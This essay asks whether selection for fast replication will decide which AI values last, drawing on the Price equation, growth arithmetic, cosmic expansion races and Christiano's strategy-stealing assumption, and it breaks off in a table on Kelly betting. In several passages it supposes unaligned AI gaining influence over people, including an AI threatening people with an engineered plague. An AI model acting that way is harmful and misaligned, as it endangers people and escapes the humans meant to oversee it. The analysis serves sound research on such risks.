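# Will Selection for Fast Replication Decide Which AI Values Last?

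## What would it mean for selection to decide which AI values last?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software, which a computer can copy in seconds. If many AI systems come to copy themselves, gather resources and compete with one another, the kind that multiplies fastest will in time make up most of them, whether or not anyone wanted it to spread. The worry is that the values people first gave to AI would then stop mattering. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a scenario like this, which he calls speculative but more realistic than the happy alternative. Companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI agents, the agents build their own successors, and the "intentions of the original human design will quickly become irrelevant". He finds little reassurance in the slowness of biological evolution, because evolution depends on the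 number of generations, and many AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

The worry depends on values substantially affecting how fast AIs spread. An AI that wants to cure diseases and an AI that wants to own the galaxy both need computers, energy and money first, and they may get them in much the same way. If they do, many values could spread at nearly the same pace, and those that started with the largest share would still have it much later.

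The question is older than the AI systems it now concerns. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked it about colonists spreading from star to star, and in *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) asked it about humanity's descendants, including minds that run on computers. Since 2012 the debate has turned to how much good values would slow their holders' spread, and by 2025 the competitors under discussion were mostly AI value systems.

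### What the terms mean

An agent's value system is what it ultimately wants, as distinct from what it does to get it. Two trading programs with different value systems may make identical trades, one to fund hospitals and the other to accumulate paper clips. Alignment means giving an AI the values or aims its makers intended. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant, so an aligned AI has good values only if its makers' aims were good.

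Replication speed is how fast an agent, its copies and successors, and the resources they hold grow in number or amount. The definition includes successors because an agent that multiplies quickly may still design poor ones. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models programs that write their own descendants. He finds that long-run success depends on what he calls the lineage exponent, which is roughly the average growth of a program's whole line of descent, compounded over the generations. For example, a lineage that grows tenfold in one generation and shrinks to a twentieth of that size in the next ends up half as large as it started.

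A growth advantage is the difference in replication speed between two value systems that comes from the values themselves. For example, Hendrycks says that an AI whose rule is never to break the law has fewer options than one whose rule is never to get caught, and he expects the less scrupulous AI to do better in general. Cheap electricity may also help one lineage pull ahead, but it is not a growth advantage in this sense, because rivals can buy the same electricity without changing their values, whereas they would have to stop caring about the law to gain whatever speed comes from indifference to it.

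### The three conditions for selection

Selection is the change in a population's make-up that results when some heritable types grow in number faster than others. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success (inheritance), and some kinds survive and multiply better than others (differences in reproduction). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, which could be culture as well as genes, so his conditions can also apply to software.

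*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how selection might act on AI models. A line of models multiplies when people deploy it, varies through training, and competes for computing power, capital and attention. No model in the line needs to want copies of itself for this to happen.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers and two AI lineages, A and B, which differ only in their values. A runs on 900 servers and B on 100. Each month the owner leases the servers out again in proportion to what each lineage earned, and a copy of B earns 10 per cent more than a copy of A because B's values let it take work that A turns down. After one month B has about 109 servers. After 23 months it has half of them, and in just under four years it has nine tenths. B gains these servers without any copy of A changing its values or any copy of B attacking anyone.

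The process stops if any one condition is missing. If every copy had A's values, there would be nothing to select. If A and B earned the same, the split would stay at 900 to 100. If the owner wiped all the servers each month and gave nine in ten of the new copies A's values, regardless of what each server had run before, B's higher earnings would not increase its share.

Biologists have a formula that holds all three conditions at once, the Price equation, which Harris derives before building his own model. Let z be any trait, f the growth of each type over one period, and f̄ the average growth of the whole population. Then:

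change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[(f/f̄) × (z of the copy − z of the parent)]

Cov, the covariance, measures how far the trait and fast growth go together. It is zero if all individuals are alike or all grow equally fast. E is the average over the population, and the term beginning with E is the change due to copying. In the data centre example, z is 1 for a server that runs B and 0 for a server that runs A, so the average of z is B's share. In the first month the covariance is 0.0089, which raises B's share from 10 per cent to 10.89 per cent, and the copying term is zero because the copies are exact. If one in ten new copies of B came out with A's values, the copying term would be −0.0109, and B's share would fall even though B earns more.

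Writers disagree about how close real AI systems come to this picture. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call for immediate regulation and dispute the philosopher Maarten Boudry's charge that they overstate how near the danger is. Harris points out that humans still decide which programs get computing power.

The list doesn't include competition for something scarce, which many people take to be the heart of Darwin's idea. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, and selection still occurs if one strain divides faster. The same holds for servers. Suppose the supply is unlimited, and A doubles every year while B grows by a factor of 2.2. After 23 years, A has about 7.5 billion servers, half of the total. After another 23 years, its share is down to a tenth, although it has grown the whole time and never lost a machine.

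For values, "lasting" can mean surviving or keeping a share of the world's wealth. Bostrom distinguishes a losing type that runs out of resources and dies out from one that lives on indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while its share of wealth falls towards zero. He notes that strict property rights might protect what such a type already owns but would not reserve for it anything still unowned. He counts the shrinking share as a disaster too, because the faster type uses up resources that could have served something better. That judgement depends on what one thinks the resources are for. Someone who wants only a safe home for humanity could accept a tiny share of a very large universe, provided that the share were secure.

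### Labour, values and the things valued

The worry is about whether human values will last, which is a separate question from whether human workers will. Human labour will probably lose, because people will seldom be the efficient choice once machines can do almost any job better and more cheaply. But human values need not lose with it, since machines could do the work in accordance with those values.

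Human values could last even if nobody ever paid a human to do anything again, because the values that direct work need not belong to whoever does it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values that direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The guard may be far stronger than anyone in the family, and the children's safety does not depend on the parents' ability to win a fight. AI systems could similarly earn money, build factories and defend territory in competition with other AI systems, then hand over the proceeds for purposes that people chose.

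The arrangement can fail in at least two ways. The guard may not do what the parents want, which is the alignment problem. Or the guard may be perfectly loyal and the family may still fall behind, because it spends on its children what a childless rival spends on hiring more guards. Better alignment would not remove this disadvantage, which comes from what the parents value. The arrangement also idealises by separating labour, values and the things valued. People mostly work for their own benefit and combine all three in one body, and AI training may not produce a goal that is separate from the skills that serve it.

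### Four cases

How much early alignment matters depends on how large the growth advantages are, how long the competition runs, and whether anything cuts it short. Four cases cover the main possibilities.

**(a) Values hardly affect speed.** In this case, starting shares persist. If B's edge over A in the data centre were one part in a million per month instead of one part in ten, B would need about 183,000 years to reach half the servers. Early alignment therefore matters a great deal, because AI systems end the expansion with values close to those they started with. This requires faithful copying, since copying errors can change values even when selection does not act on them. In the lineages of language models that *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes, content under selection adapted, while content that made no difference to selection drifted.

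**(b) Values affect speed strongly, and the competition is long.** In this case selection decides which values last. A head start delays the outcome, but by surprisingly little. If A had begun with 999 of every thousand servers instead of 900, B's 10 per cent edge would still have let it catch up in about six years instead of two. Good initial alignment therefore matters much less than in (a), unless it is so complete that no fast-growing rival ever appears. Bostrom thinks this is too much to hope for, partly because some people alive now would gladly make many copies of themselves if they could.

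If selection decides, the fastest-growing AI systems win, and these need not be the most harmful ones. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that help people can win even when helping slows their own growth, as long as people repair helpful lineages first after a breakdown that hits many copies at once. This advantage can disappear when the AI systems learn to repair themselves. Alignment that people imposed by controlling deployment also erodes after the controls end, if nothing else rewards it. So even where selection happens to favour behaviour that is good for people, that behaviour depends on current incentives much more than on the makers' original intentions.

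**(c) One party wins early.** Its values then determine which values last, because selection has no time to work. The result is usually called a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that this power can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The power could be an AI, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or even a self-enforcing moral code that spreads everywhere. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. One route to a singleton is a technological lead so large that the leader can stop everyone else from catching up.

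Alignment matters more in (c) than anywhere else. If the winner is an AI, the values it has when it wins count, including any its makers gave it by mistake. If the winner is a group of people whose AI obeys them, the group's aims count, good or bad. Bostrom observes that a badly run state today may lose out to better-run neighbours or learn from them, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours.

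**(d) The parties stop or limit the competition by agreement.** Their agreement then determines what lasts. They might fix everyone's shares, tax the fast growers or forbid certain kinds of agent. Alignment matters indirectly here, because it affects who negotiates and what they want. An AI will press for its makers' interests if they aligned it well, and otherwise for whatever unintended aims it has. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants, meaning their goals, strategies and habits, depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Partial agreements may not be enough. Bostrom argues that a single power that holds back growth at home loses ground to powers that do not, and selection then resumes among the powers. A binding agreement that covers everyone is a kind of singleton, so (c) and (d) can lead to similar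 worlds.

One history can pass through several of these cases, and the outcome then depends on the timing. Suppose A and B compete as in (b) until they sign an agreement that freezes their shares. A keeps 74 per cent of the servers if they sign after one year, but less than 9 per cent if they sign after four.

The line between (a) and (b) also depends on which value systems are competing, because a growth advantage is always relative to another value system. If ninety-nine value systems grow at exactly the same rate, their shares relative to one another stay constant. But if a hundredth grows noticeably faster, all ninety-nine lose share to it.

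## How large must a growth advantage be to decide the outcome?

How far a faster-growing value system pulls ahead depends on the size of its growth advantage and on how much room there is to grow. Because only a finite amount of matter is within reach, a compounding growth advantage well below 1 per cent changes the final shares little. Much smaller differences can matter in a race between spacecraft.

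### Compound growth

Suppose two types start with amounts A1 and A2 and grow exponentially at rates r1 and r2. After time t:

size of type 1 / size of type 2 = (A1 / A2) × e^((r1 − r2)t)

Nobody knows whether future AI systems would double in hours or in decades, so it is easier to measure growth in doublings than in time. If type 1's growth rate is higher than type 2's by a fraction ε, then while type 2 doubles N times, growing by a factor of 2^N, type 1 grows by a factor of 2^((1+ε)N). The ratio of type 1 to type 2 therefore grows by a factor of 2^(εN).

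The fraction ε compares rates of doubling, which are easy to confuse with growth per period. If a lineage multiplies by 2.2 each year while its rival doubles, it completes about 1.14 doublings for each of its rival's, so ε is about 14 per cent.

A population that starts as one kilogram of machinery would need only about 170 doublings to turn all the ordinary matter within reach of Earth into more of itself. This figure is a rough illustration, not a published estimate, though its main input is published. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth now can get beyond galaxies that are currently 16.5 billion light-years away. The region inside that limit holds about 20 billion galaxies and a total mass-energy of around 10^53 kg. About 69 per cent of this is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the universe's expansion accelerate, and most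 of the rest is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. That leaves between 10^51 and 10^52 kg of ordinary matter.

| Growth advantage of the faster type | Final ratio from equal starts | Slower type's final share from equal starts | Slower type's final share if it starts with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 to 1 | 47% | 89% |
| 1% | 3.2 to 1 | 24% | 73% |
| 2% | 11 to 1 | 9% | 46% |
| 5% | 360 to 1 | 0.3% | 2% |
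| 10% | 130,000 to 1 | 0.0008% | 0.007% |

If two types start out equal, a growth advantage of 0.1 per cent barely changes their shares over 170 doublings. An advantage of 1 per cent leaves the slower type with about a quarter of the total, 4 per cent leaves it with about a hundredth, and 10 per cent leaves it with almost nothing. If the slower type starts ahead, an advantage of 2 per cent is enough to erase a lead of nine to one over the same period, and 6 per cent is enough to erase a lead of 999 to one.

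The 10 per cent row slightly overstates the faster type's lead, because the faster type would run out of matter before the slower one finished its 170 doublings. If the faster type makes the 170 doublings instead, the ratio is still about 45,000 to 1 in its favour.

The count of doublings is less uncertain than the estimate of matter it is based on. Ord points out that 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or a very thin gas between the galaxies, and that both may be impossible to use. Excluding them lowers the count by about three. Starting with a thousand tonnes of machinery instead of a kilogram lowers it by twenty. A 1 per cent advantage would need 1,700 doublings to be as decisive as a 10 per cent one, and no plausible correction to these assumptions would bring the count close to that.

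### When travel sets the pace

Growth cannot stay exponential through all 170 doublings, although the table treats it that way. Exponential growth requires each new machine to find fresh material as easily as its parent did. That is conceivable within the solar system, where growing from one kilogram to the mass of the Sun takes about 101 doublings and light crosses the planets' orbits in hours. Beyond the solar system, machines in the middle of the expanding region have nothing left to convert, and only those near the edge can expand.

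If a group expands at a constant speed, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, models the resources a group can gather around its home this way. Doubling the volume means extending the radius by 26 per cent. If the edge moves at nearly the speed of light, that takes about 260 years for a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius and about 260 million years for one a billion light-years in radius.

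Under cubic growth, an advantage in speed stops compounding. If one of two civilisations that never meet spreads 10 per cent faster, it ends up with about 1.33 times the other's volume, however long they spread. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models civilisations that appear at random across the universe and spread until they run into one another. In its equations, the share of space a type of civilisation takes depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. A type that spreads a tenth as fast therefore takes the same share if it appears a thousand times as often.

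Timing matters a great deal in this model too. In Olson's standard scenario, a very early civilisation can expect several hundred times the volume of one that starts today. He also compares two types that differ in speed. One spreads at 52 per cent of the speed of light but needs 100 million years to take over the matter it reaches, while the other spreads at 50 per cent and needs only 10 million. The faster type does better than the slower one if it starts early but worse if it starts late, when space is crowded, so a 4 per cent advantage in speed does not decide the outcome by itself.

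When rivals start from the same place at the same time, very small differences between them could in principle decide the outcome, because the faster one arrives first everywhere. Sandberg concludes that the group with more resources can use them to travel faster and shut the other out completely, unless it is taken by surprise.

A head start protects the slower side. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay. A separation in space has a similar effect to a head start in time. Suppose two civilisations ten light-years apart launch together, at nearly the speed of light, with probes that keep perfect time. Geometry then implies that the slower one gets 49.9 per cent of the reachable region if it is slower by one part in a trillion, an eighth if it is slower by six parts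 in ten billion, and about one part in 8,000 if it is slower by six parts in a billion.

An advantage has to reach a few per cent to decide the outcome of compound growth near home, but a few parts in a billion would be enough in a perfectly regular race between neighbours. Anyone who hopes that good values can keep up in such a race has to show that those values reduce speed by almost nothing.

Once all resources are claimed, neither calculation applies, and the shares change only if one side can seize what another holds. Sandberg assumes neither side can, because a defender could destroy its resources rather than surrender them.

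### Eudaimonians and Locusts

A thought experiment from 2012 was an attempt to show that. Two advanced civilisations live near each other in an otherwise empty universe and begin to colonise it at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want to spread as fast as possible, and they create little welfare, or even misery, on the way. If the Locusts are bound to take nearly everything, there is little point in working for a good outcome in advance. But if the two sides split the universe evenly, and nobody wastes much of it, the result is half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

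The argument that they would split it evenly starts from the fact that the Eudaimonians can wait. Unlike the family that loses ground to a childless rival, they don't need to spend anything on happy lives during the race. They can expand almost as fast as physics allows until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then put their resources to use.

Waiting still requires some extra storage, because the probes must carry a record of the goals to pursue after the expansion. The fastest way to colonise space is probably with self-replicating probes, often called von Neumann probes. Each one lands, builds more probes from local material and sends them on. To do this it must carry an AI system to run the operation, maps of the sky and a large library of engineering knowledge. Together these might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions for what to do afterwards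 might add a billionth to that. They could describe the desired world in full or simply tell the probe to obey orders that arrive after the frontier has moved on.

The data is also a small part of the probe. Engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment could outweigh the storage by a factor of a thousand or more. A billionth of a thousandth is a trillionth, so the instructions might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 of a light-year behind the Locusts and arrive less than four days after them.

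No engineer has designed such a probe, and the figure of one trillionth is a guess. If the true figure were a thousand times larger, the Eudaimonians would arrive ten years late over the same distance and would do badly in a perfectly regular race between neighbours. The argument therefore also depends on real races being irregular. Distances between stars vary, meteorites and exploding stars destroy some probes, and some stops go better than others.

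A made-up case shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose probes stop to rebuild every million light-years, and luck makes each stop about a year shorter or longer than planned. Over 10,000 stops, most of this variation cancels out, but it typically leaves a line of probes about 100 years ahead of or behind schedule. A systematic delay of four days is negligible by comparison. Even with a delay of ten years, the Eudaimonians would arrive first at about 47 per cent of destinations. This assumes that each side sends one line of probes to each destination. If each side sent thousands, the first arrival times would vary less, and a steady difference in speed would matter more.

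A common speed limit would also help the Eudaimonians. Sandberg considers several possible limits, such as the speed at which collisions with interstellar dust destroy a probe. He notes that once both sides travel at the limit, neither has an advantage, and launching becomes a gamble on whose probe has the better journey.

The plan also has a natural stopping point. A probe that settles the last galaxy within reach has nowhere left to expand, so it loses nothing by switching to creating happy lives. Colonies well behind the frontier could stop sooner, since their chance of affecting the race shrinks as unclaimed galaxies run out.

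All this applies to values whose holders are willing to wait. A civilisation that insists on feeding and entertaining a large population during the early doublings grows more slowly, and the table shows the effect of a growth rate that is a few per cent lower.

### Why the race has an end

The argument fails in an endless space full of unclaimed resources. If the Locusts are faster by one part in a trillion, they must travel 10 trillion light-years to close a gap of ten light-years, but after that they stay ahead. After a trillion trillion light-years, they would be a trillion light-years ahead and would have surrounded the Eudaimonians. The Eudaimonians would keep a sphere about 5 trillion light-years in radius, but their share of the total territory would keep shrinking towards zero.

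Slower replicators could not rely on luck either. The lead from a steady difference in speed grows in proportion to distance, while the lead from luck grows only with the square root of distance, so in a race that never ends, even the smallest steady speed penalty would eventually outweigh luck. With stops every million light-years, the four-day delay would matter as much as chance after roughly 10^18 light-years.

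Our universe appears to leave no room for such distances. The space between clusters of galaxies is stretching, and on the standard cosmological model it will eventually double in length about every 12 billion years. It helps to measure distance on a map that stretches along with space, so that far-off galaxies keep their places on it. Once the doubling is regular, a ray of light that crosses a certain stretch of the map in one period of 12 billion years crosses half as much in the next, then a quarter. Those steps add up to a finite total. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives it as:

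R_max = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to infinity ≈ 16.6 billion light-years

Here c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space at time t compared with today. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion light-years comes from the same kind of calculation. The Locusts would need to travel 10 trillion light-years to make up the separation, which is about 600 times as far as anything can go.

Ord shows that a probe travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach only that fraction of the distance light can, so at a tenth of light speed a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Most of the expansion would also happen early. Within 30 billion years, a civilisation travelling at light speed or a constant fraction of it would get to half of the galaxies it could ever reach, and within 100 billion years it would get to 99 per cent of them.

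Within about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will have lost contact with all the others. Ours, the Local Group, has 55 known galaxies. After that, selection could continue within each group, but nothing in one group could take anything from another.

The same limit makes it risky to send probes out first and decide later what they should do. Ord calculates that a delay of a billion years would put about a fifth of the currently reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 10 billion years about four fifths. This applies to messages as well as ships. If the Eudaimonians took 10 billion years to work out what a good world looks like, their orders from home would never reach most of the colonies waiting for them.

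Whether the limit is real depends on the future of dark energy. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) states that a horizon of this kind exists only if the expansion accelerates and approaches at least an exponential pace. But Ord finds that only a finite number of galaxies are reachable under a range of slower accelerations too. The integral supports his finding, since it stays finite whenever a(t) grows as t^n with n > 1.

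Recent evidence on dark energy is unsettled. In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported relief among astronomers that the acceleration had survived a challenge. Five months later, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) described results from a survey of millions of galaxies that suggest the expansion is not behaving as expected and hint at a remote possibility that it will one day reverse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a simple model to data of this kind and finds a 93.8 per cent probability that dark energy has a form that would eventually make the universe collapse. That figure is conditional on the paper's model, choice of data and starting assumptions, so it is not the overall probability of a collapse.

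A collapse of the universe would also end the race, because light can cover only a finite distance before everything comes back together, so the case for the Locusts would still fail. But a collapse would hurt the Eudaimonians by setting a deadline for the happy lives they had put off.

In the troublesome case between these two, the expansion stops accelerating but never reverses, and a civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would give it unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed by the time anyone arrived, and because a civilisation in a large enough universe would eventually meet others on every side. Neighbours can limit a civilisation much more than expansion does. In Olson's standard scenario, a civilisation that starts today ends up with an average of 0.31 cubic billion light-years, while light sent out today would sweep through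 about 20,000. But Olson chose the number of civilisations in that scenario for convenience, and nobody knows the true number.

### Foresight, defence and suffering

Robin Hanson largely accepted the 2012 argument in a reply soon after it appeared. He thought that whoever controls a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of the resources left at the end. To do this, they must be patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first, and to start using a place only when it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the competition there. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

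One answer is that self-control may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human being. A person who has raced for a thousand years might forget what the race was for, or come to enjoy it, but a machine need not. This answer seems right, but it assumes that alignment succeeds and that copies of copies will still have the same aims billions of years later.

Hanson also pointed to a passage in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that supports the plan better than his warning might suggest. If every colony used all its resources to catch up with the frontier, the wave of colonists would leave wreckage and abandoned settlements behind it. But a lineage can stay competitive even if its colonies far behind the frontier occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settlers who stay put. Selection works against this only weakly, and a few such settlers could repopulate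 a whole region.

Those settlers would be hard to remove, because Hanson assumes that defending a settled place takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Who lives in a region long after the wave has passed would depend on which frontier colonists left people behind, and how early. He calls these choices somewhat arbitrary, since competition did little to shape them. The original makers could therefore still determine them through early alignment. But they would need descendants at the frontier to carry out those choices, and Hanson expects the lineages there to be close to the fastest possible.

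Critics of the plan also ask what happens if settled systems are not safe. The Eudaimonians could then never stop racing, and any resources they used for happy lives would be unavailable for defence, while the Locusts could put everything into weapons. The reply is that interstellar distances are very large, and that even a threatened civilisation could use its resources before anyone took them.

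Computation requires less energy as the universe cools, and Ord calculates that in 500 billion years a given amount of energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computing as it does now. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such temperatures, and some physicists have questioned the idea. If anything like this gain is possible, a civilisation that had to hurry would lose most of the computing it could have done by waiting, even if nobody ever attacked it.

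Another worry is that the race itself might be full of suffering. The systems that steer the probes could be sentient, and a probe that ran out of energy might experience something like starvation. If most probes fail, and defence later uses up much of what the winners hold, the misery could outweigh the happiness. The reply to this worry is stronger, because probes and their factories consist mostly of engines, fuel and machinery, with little computing in them, and a probe would spend most of its journey on standby. The minds that a civilisation created on purpose, with the resources of whole galaxies, would vastly outnumber the ones that ran the expansion. The critic who raised the worry added that he had probably been too pessimistic. The reply applies only to the Eudaimonians, since the Locusts create no happy lives to outweigh the suffering in their probes.

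It is also unclear why anyone would fund the Eudaimonian probes. Sponsors would get no return from happy people a billion light-years away, and a probe that only replicates is simpler to build. But the first launches would take a huge mobilisation of resources, and few people would support a machine whose only purpose is to make more of itself. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers scientific information or a buffer against alien colonists. Nobody knows how many sponsors this would persuade. The number matters because keeping pace with the Locusts would only preserve the Eudaimonians' starting share.

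## Can an AI with any long-term goal use the fastest strategy?

The Eudaimonians can keep pace with the Locusts because they put off the happy lives until the race is over. An AI with almost any distant goal could try the same strategy, gathering resources as fast as its rivals and spending them later. If this works, selection will not separate good long-term values from bad ones. Economic theory partly supports this conclusion, but it also implies that selection acts on an agent's patience and sometimes on how it handles risk, and both depend partly on what the agent wants.

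### Why selection might favour patience

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against the common expectation that evolution will eventually eliminate kindness and favor the ruthless. Anyone who cares about the long-term future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want that future to contain. Suppose Christiano wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of herself. Before making people happy, he will gather resources too, or join with others to stop her expanding, so that he still has a share to use later.

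History seems to count against Christiano's view, since organisations that value growth for its own sake often outgrow the rest. One of his two explanations is that animals, including people most of the time, do not plan backwards from distant goals. They reproduce because they have drives that lead them to, and a creature without those drives would leave few descendants. An AI that could work out what its goal required would not need such drives.

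The other explanation is that people copy their values badly. Parents cannot give their children exactly the convictions they hold. To grow, a foundation has to hire staff, whose views slowly pull its values back towards those common among the people it can hire. Selection could therefore act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, which detailed long-term goals did not. If AI systems can give their successors exactly the goals they choose, selection can act on those goals too.

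"What natural selection selects for is patience", Christiano concluded. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth. People who care about how the next century is governed will use their political influence on that and let others win this year's disputes. After a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential values would be those of people who had cared at the start about how things would turn out, and wishes about one's own near future would have died out.

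Christiano was optimistic about what would remain once people's near-term interests were set aside. He thought their preferences would then look much like the moral views they profess. A compromise among those preferences might be worse than his own ideal by a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of a thousand. This guess about people applies to AI only if AI systems get their long-term values from people. Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that humanity would handle this above 50 per cent but below 90 per cent.

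### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019) made the idea more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

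The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does. By symmetry, all 100 parties should expect the same result, so people should end up with 99 per cent on average. Christiano credits this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor. It works for a majority but not for a minority, because some strategies work only for large groups. Trading mainly with people who share your values, for example,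 works well only if there are many of them.

The most important requirement for an AI with any long-term goal to use the fastest strategy is alignment. If engineers can build an AI that is brilliant at making paper clips but not one that is equally good at serving people, then building a brilliant AI advances only the goal of making paper clips. The strategy must also work by gaining things that are useful for many purposes. Money is the easy case, because an aligned AI can make the same trades as its rival and pay the proceeds into a different account.

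Threats are a harder case. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of them. Those who hold the other 99 per cent cannot copy this strategy, because they have far more to lose. An AI could also threaten people with an engineered plague that would not harm the AI. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it is not really true, but close enough to use as a starting point.

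One of the eleven is that people spend money on the present. If the AI devotes its whole 1 per cent to the long run and people devote only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI has about 9 per cent of the long-run influence instead of 1 per cent. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, which is right if people put their tenth into a separate fund and leave it alone, because the fund can then grow as fast as the AI's resources. But if people spend a little of everything they own every year, their share of influence keeps shrinking. For example, if both sides earn 10 per cent a year, the AI reinvests it all, and people spend 1 per cent of their wealth annually, then people's wealth grows by only 8.9 per cent a year. Starting from a 99 to 1 disadvantage, the AI catches up in a little over 450 years.

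The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in his exchange with Christiano. He argued that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against a rival that pursues its own goals. In particular, people cannot tell their AI to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people do not have to choose the strategy. They could give the AI an instruction more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company". This answers the objection only if people can trust an AI whose plans they cannot follow, so it makes Christiano's argument depend more on alignment.

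### The cost of reliable successors

Critics have a more general reason to doubt that competition will ever stop affecting which values last. The debate usually starts from the observation that an agent that values hard work will gain more than one that values leisure. The standard answer is that an agent that values leisure will, with enough foresight, work now and rest later. Critics reply that this agent must also make sure that its successors, and its own later self, still share its values, and checking this takes time and resources. An agent that is content for any successor to hold power, whatever that successor wants, can skip the check.

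How much this matters depends on how much of a lineage's resources checking takes and how often the lineage changes its design. An exact copy of a trusted program needs little checking, but a new kind of mind may need a lot. Two lineages might start out equal and redesign themselves each time they grow tenfold. One uses 5 per cent of its resources to check each new design, and the other does no checking. Over the 170 doublings it would take to use up the matter within reach, the lineage that checks goes through about 51 redesigns and ends up with 7 per cent of the total. If each check takes only 0.1 per cent of its resources, it ends up with 49 per cent. But if it redesigns itself at every doubling and each check takes 5 per cent, it ends up with less than 0.02 per cent.

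Nobody knows how much effort an AI would need to check that its goals stay the same as it improves itself. People who expect this to take little effort point out that an AI might keep its goals in a separate component and copy that component unchanged while it improves everything else. Critics answer that today's systems have no such component, and that preserving one would not guarantee the same behaviour once the rest of the AI had changed. They also observe that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' beliefs fixed. This is weak evidence, because those societies differ in many other ways and none of them could inspect or copy a mind.

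Selection would not favour complete carelessness either, because an agent that ignores what its successors want will soon have none that resemble it. The critics therefore expect competition to produce a moderate degree of faithfulness. It would be lower where new territory or new kinds of mind are opening up, because speed helps most there and checking is hardest, and higher where others have already claimed everything. Starting values could still affect the result, since competition can have several stable outcomes, and the one it reaches may depend on where it began.

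Another argument in the same debate treats suitable values and good planning as substitutes. An agent may spread quickly because it wants the things that make it spread, or because it plans well enough to do those things as a means to another goal. The first AI systems to compete may be short-sighted and inconsistent in roughly the way people are, in which case selection would change what they want. Once patient, capable planners exist, selection would mostly improve their planning.

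On this view, the values people give to AI are most vulnerable to selection before good long-term planners appear. A slow transition with many generations of mediocre planners would erode those values, while a quick one would preserve them, including any mistakes in them.

### What markets select for

Economists have worked on a narrower version of this question for more than seventy years, asking which traders end up with the money when traders with different habits compete. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that the surviving firms will be those that act as if they were seeking profit, whatever their owners are thinking. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the attempts to prove this, including one by Blume and Easley from 1992.

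The 1992 model describes each trader by two rules. A savings rule sets how much of its wealth the trader keeps invested, and a betting rule sets how it divides those savings among the possible outcomes. The model does not include what the trader wants the money for. If one trader's rules always give its share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, that trader ends up with all the wealth. A trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction as any rival and dividing its savings among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

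A simple bet shows how the second rule works. The bet pays even money and wins 60 per cent of the time. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f when it wins and by 1 − f when it loses. Its long-run growth rate per round is:

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 20 per cent. Betting 60 per cent of one's wealth on a win and 40 per cent on a loss has the same effect, because the two bets partly cancel and leave a net stake of 20 per cent. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule.

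| Share of wealth staked | Average growth per round, over all possible runs of luck | Typical growth per round in a long game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
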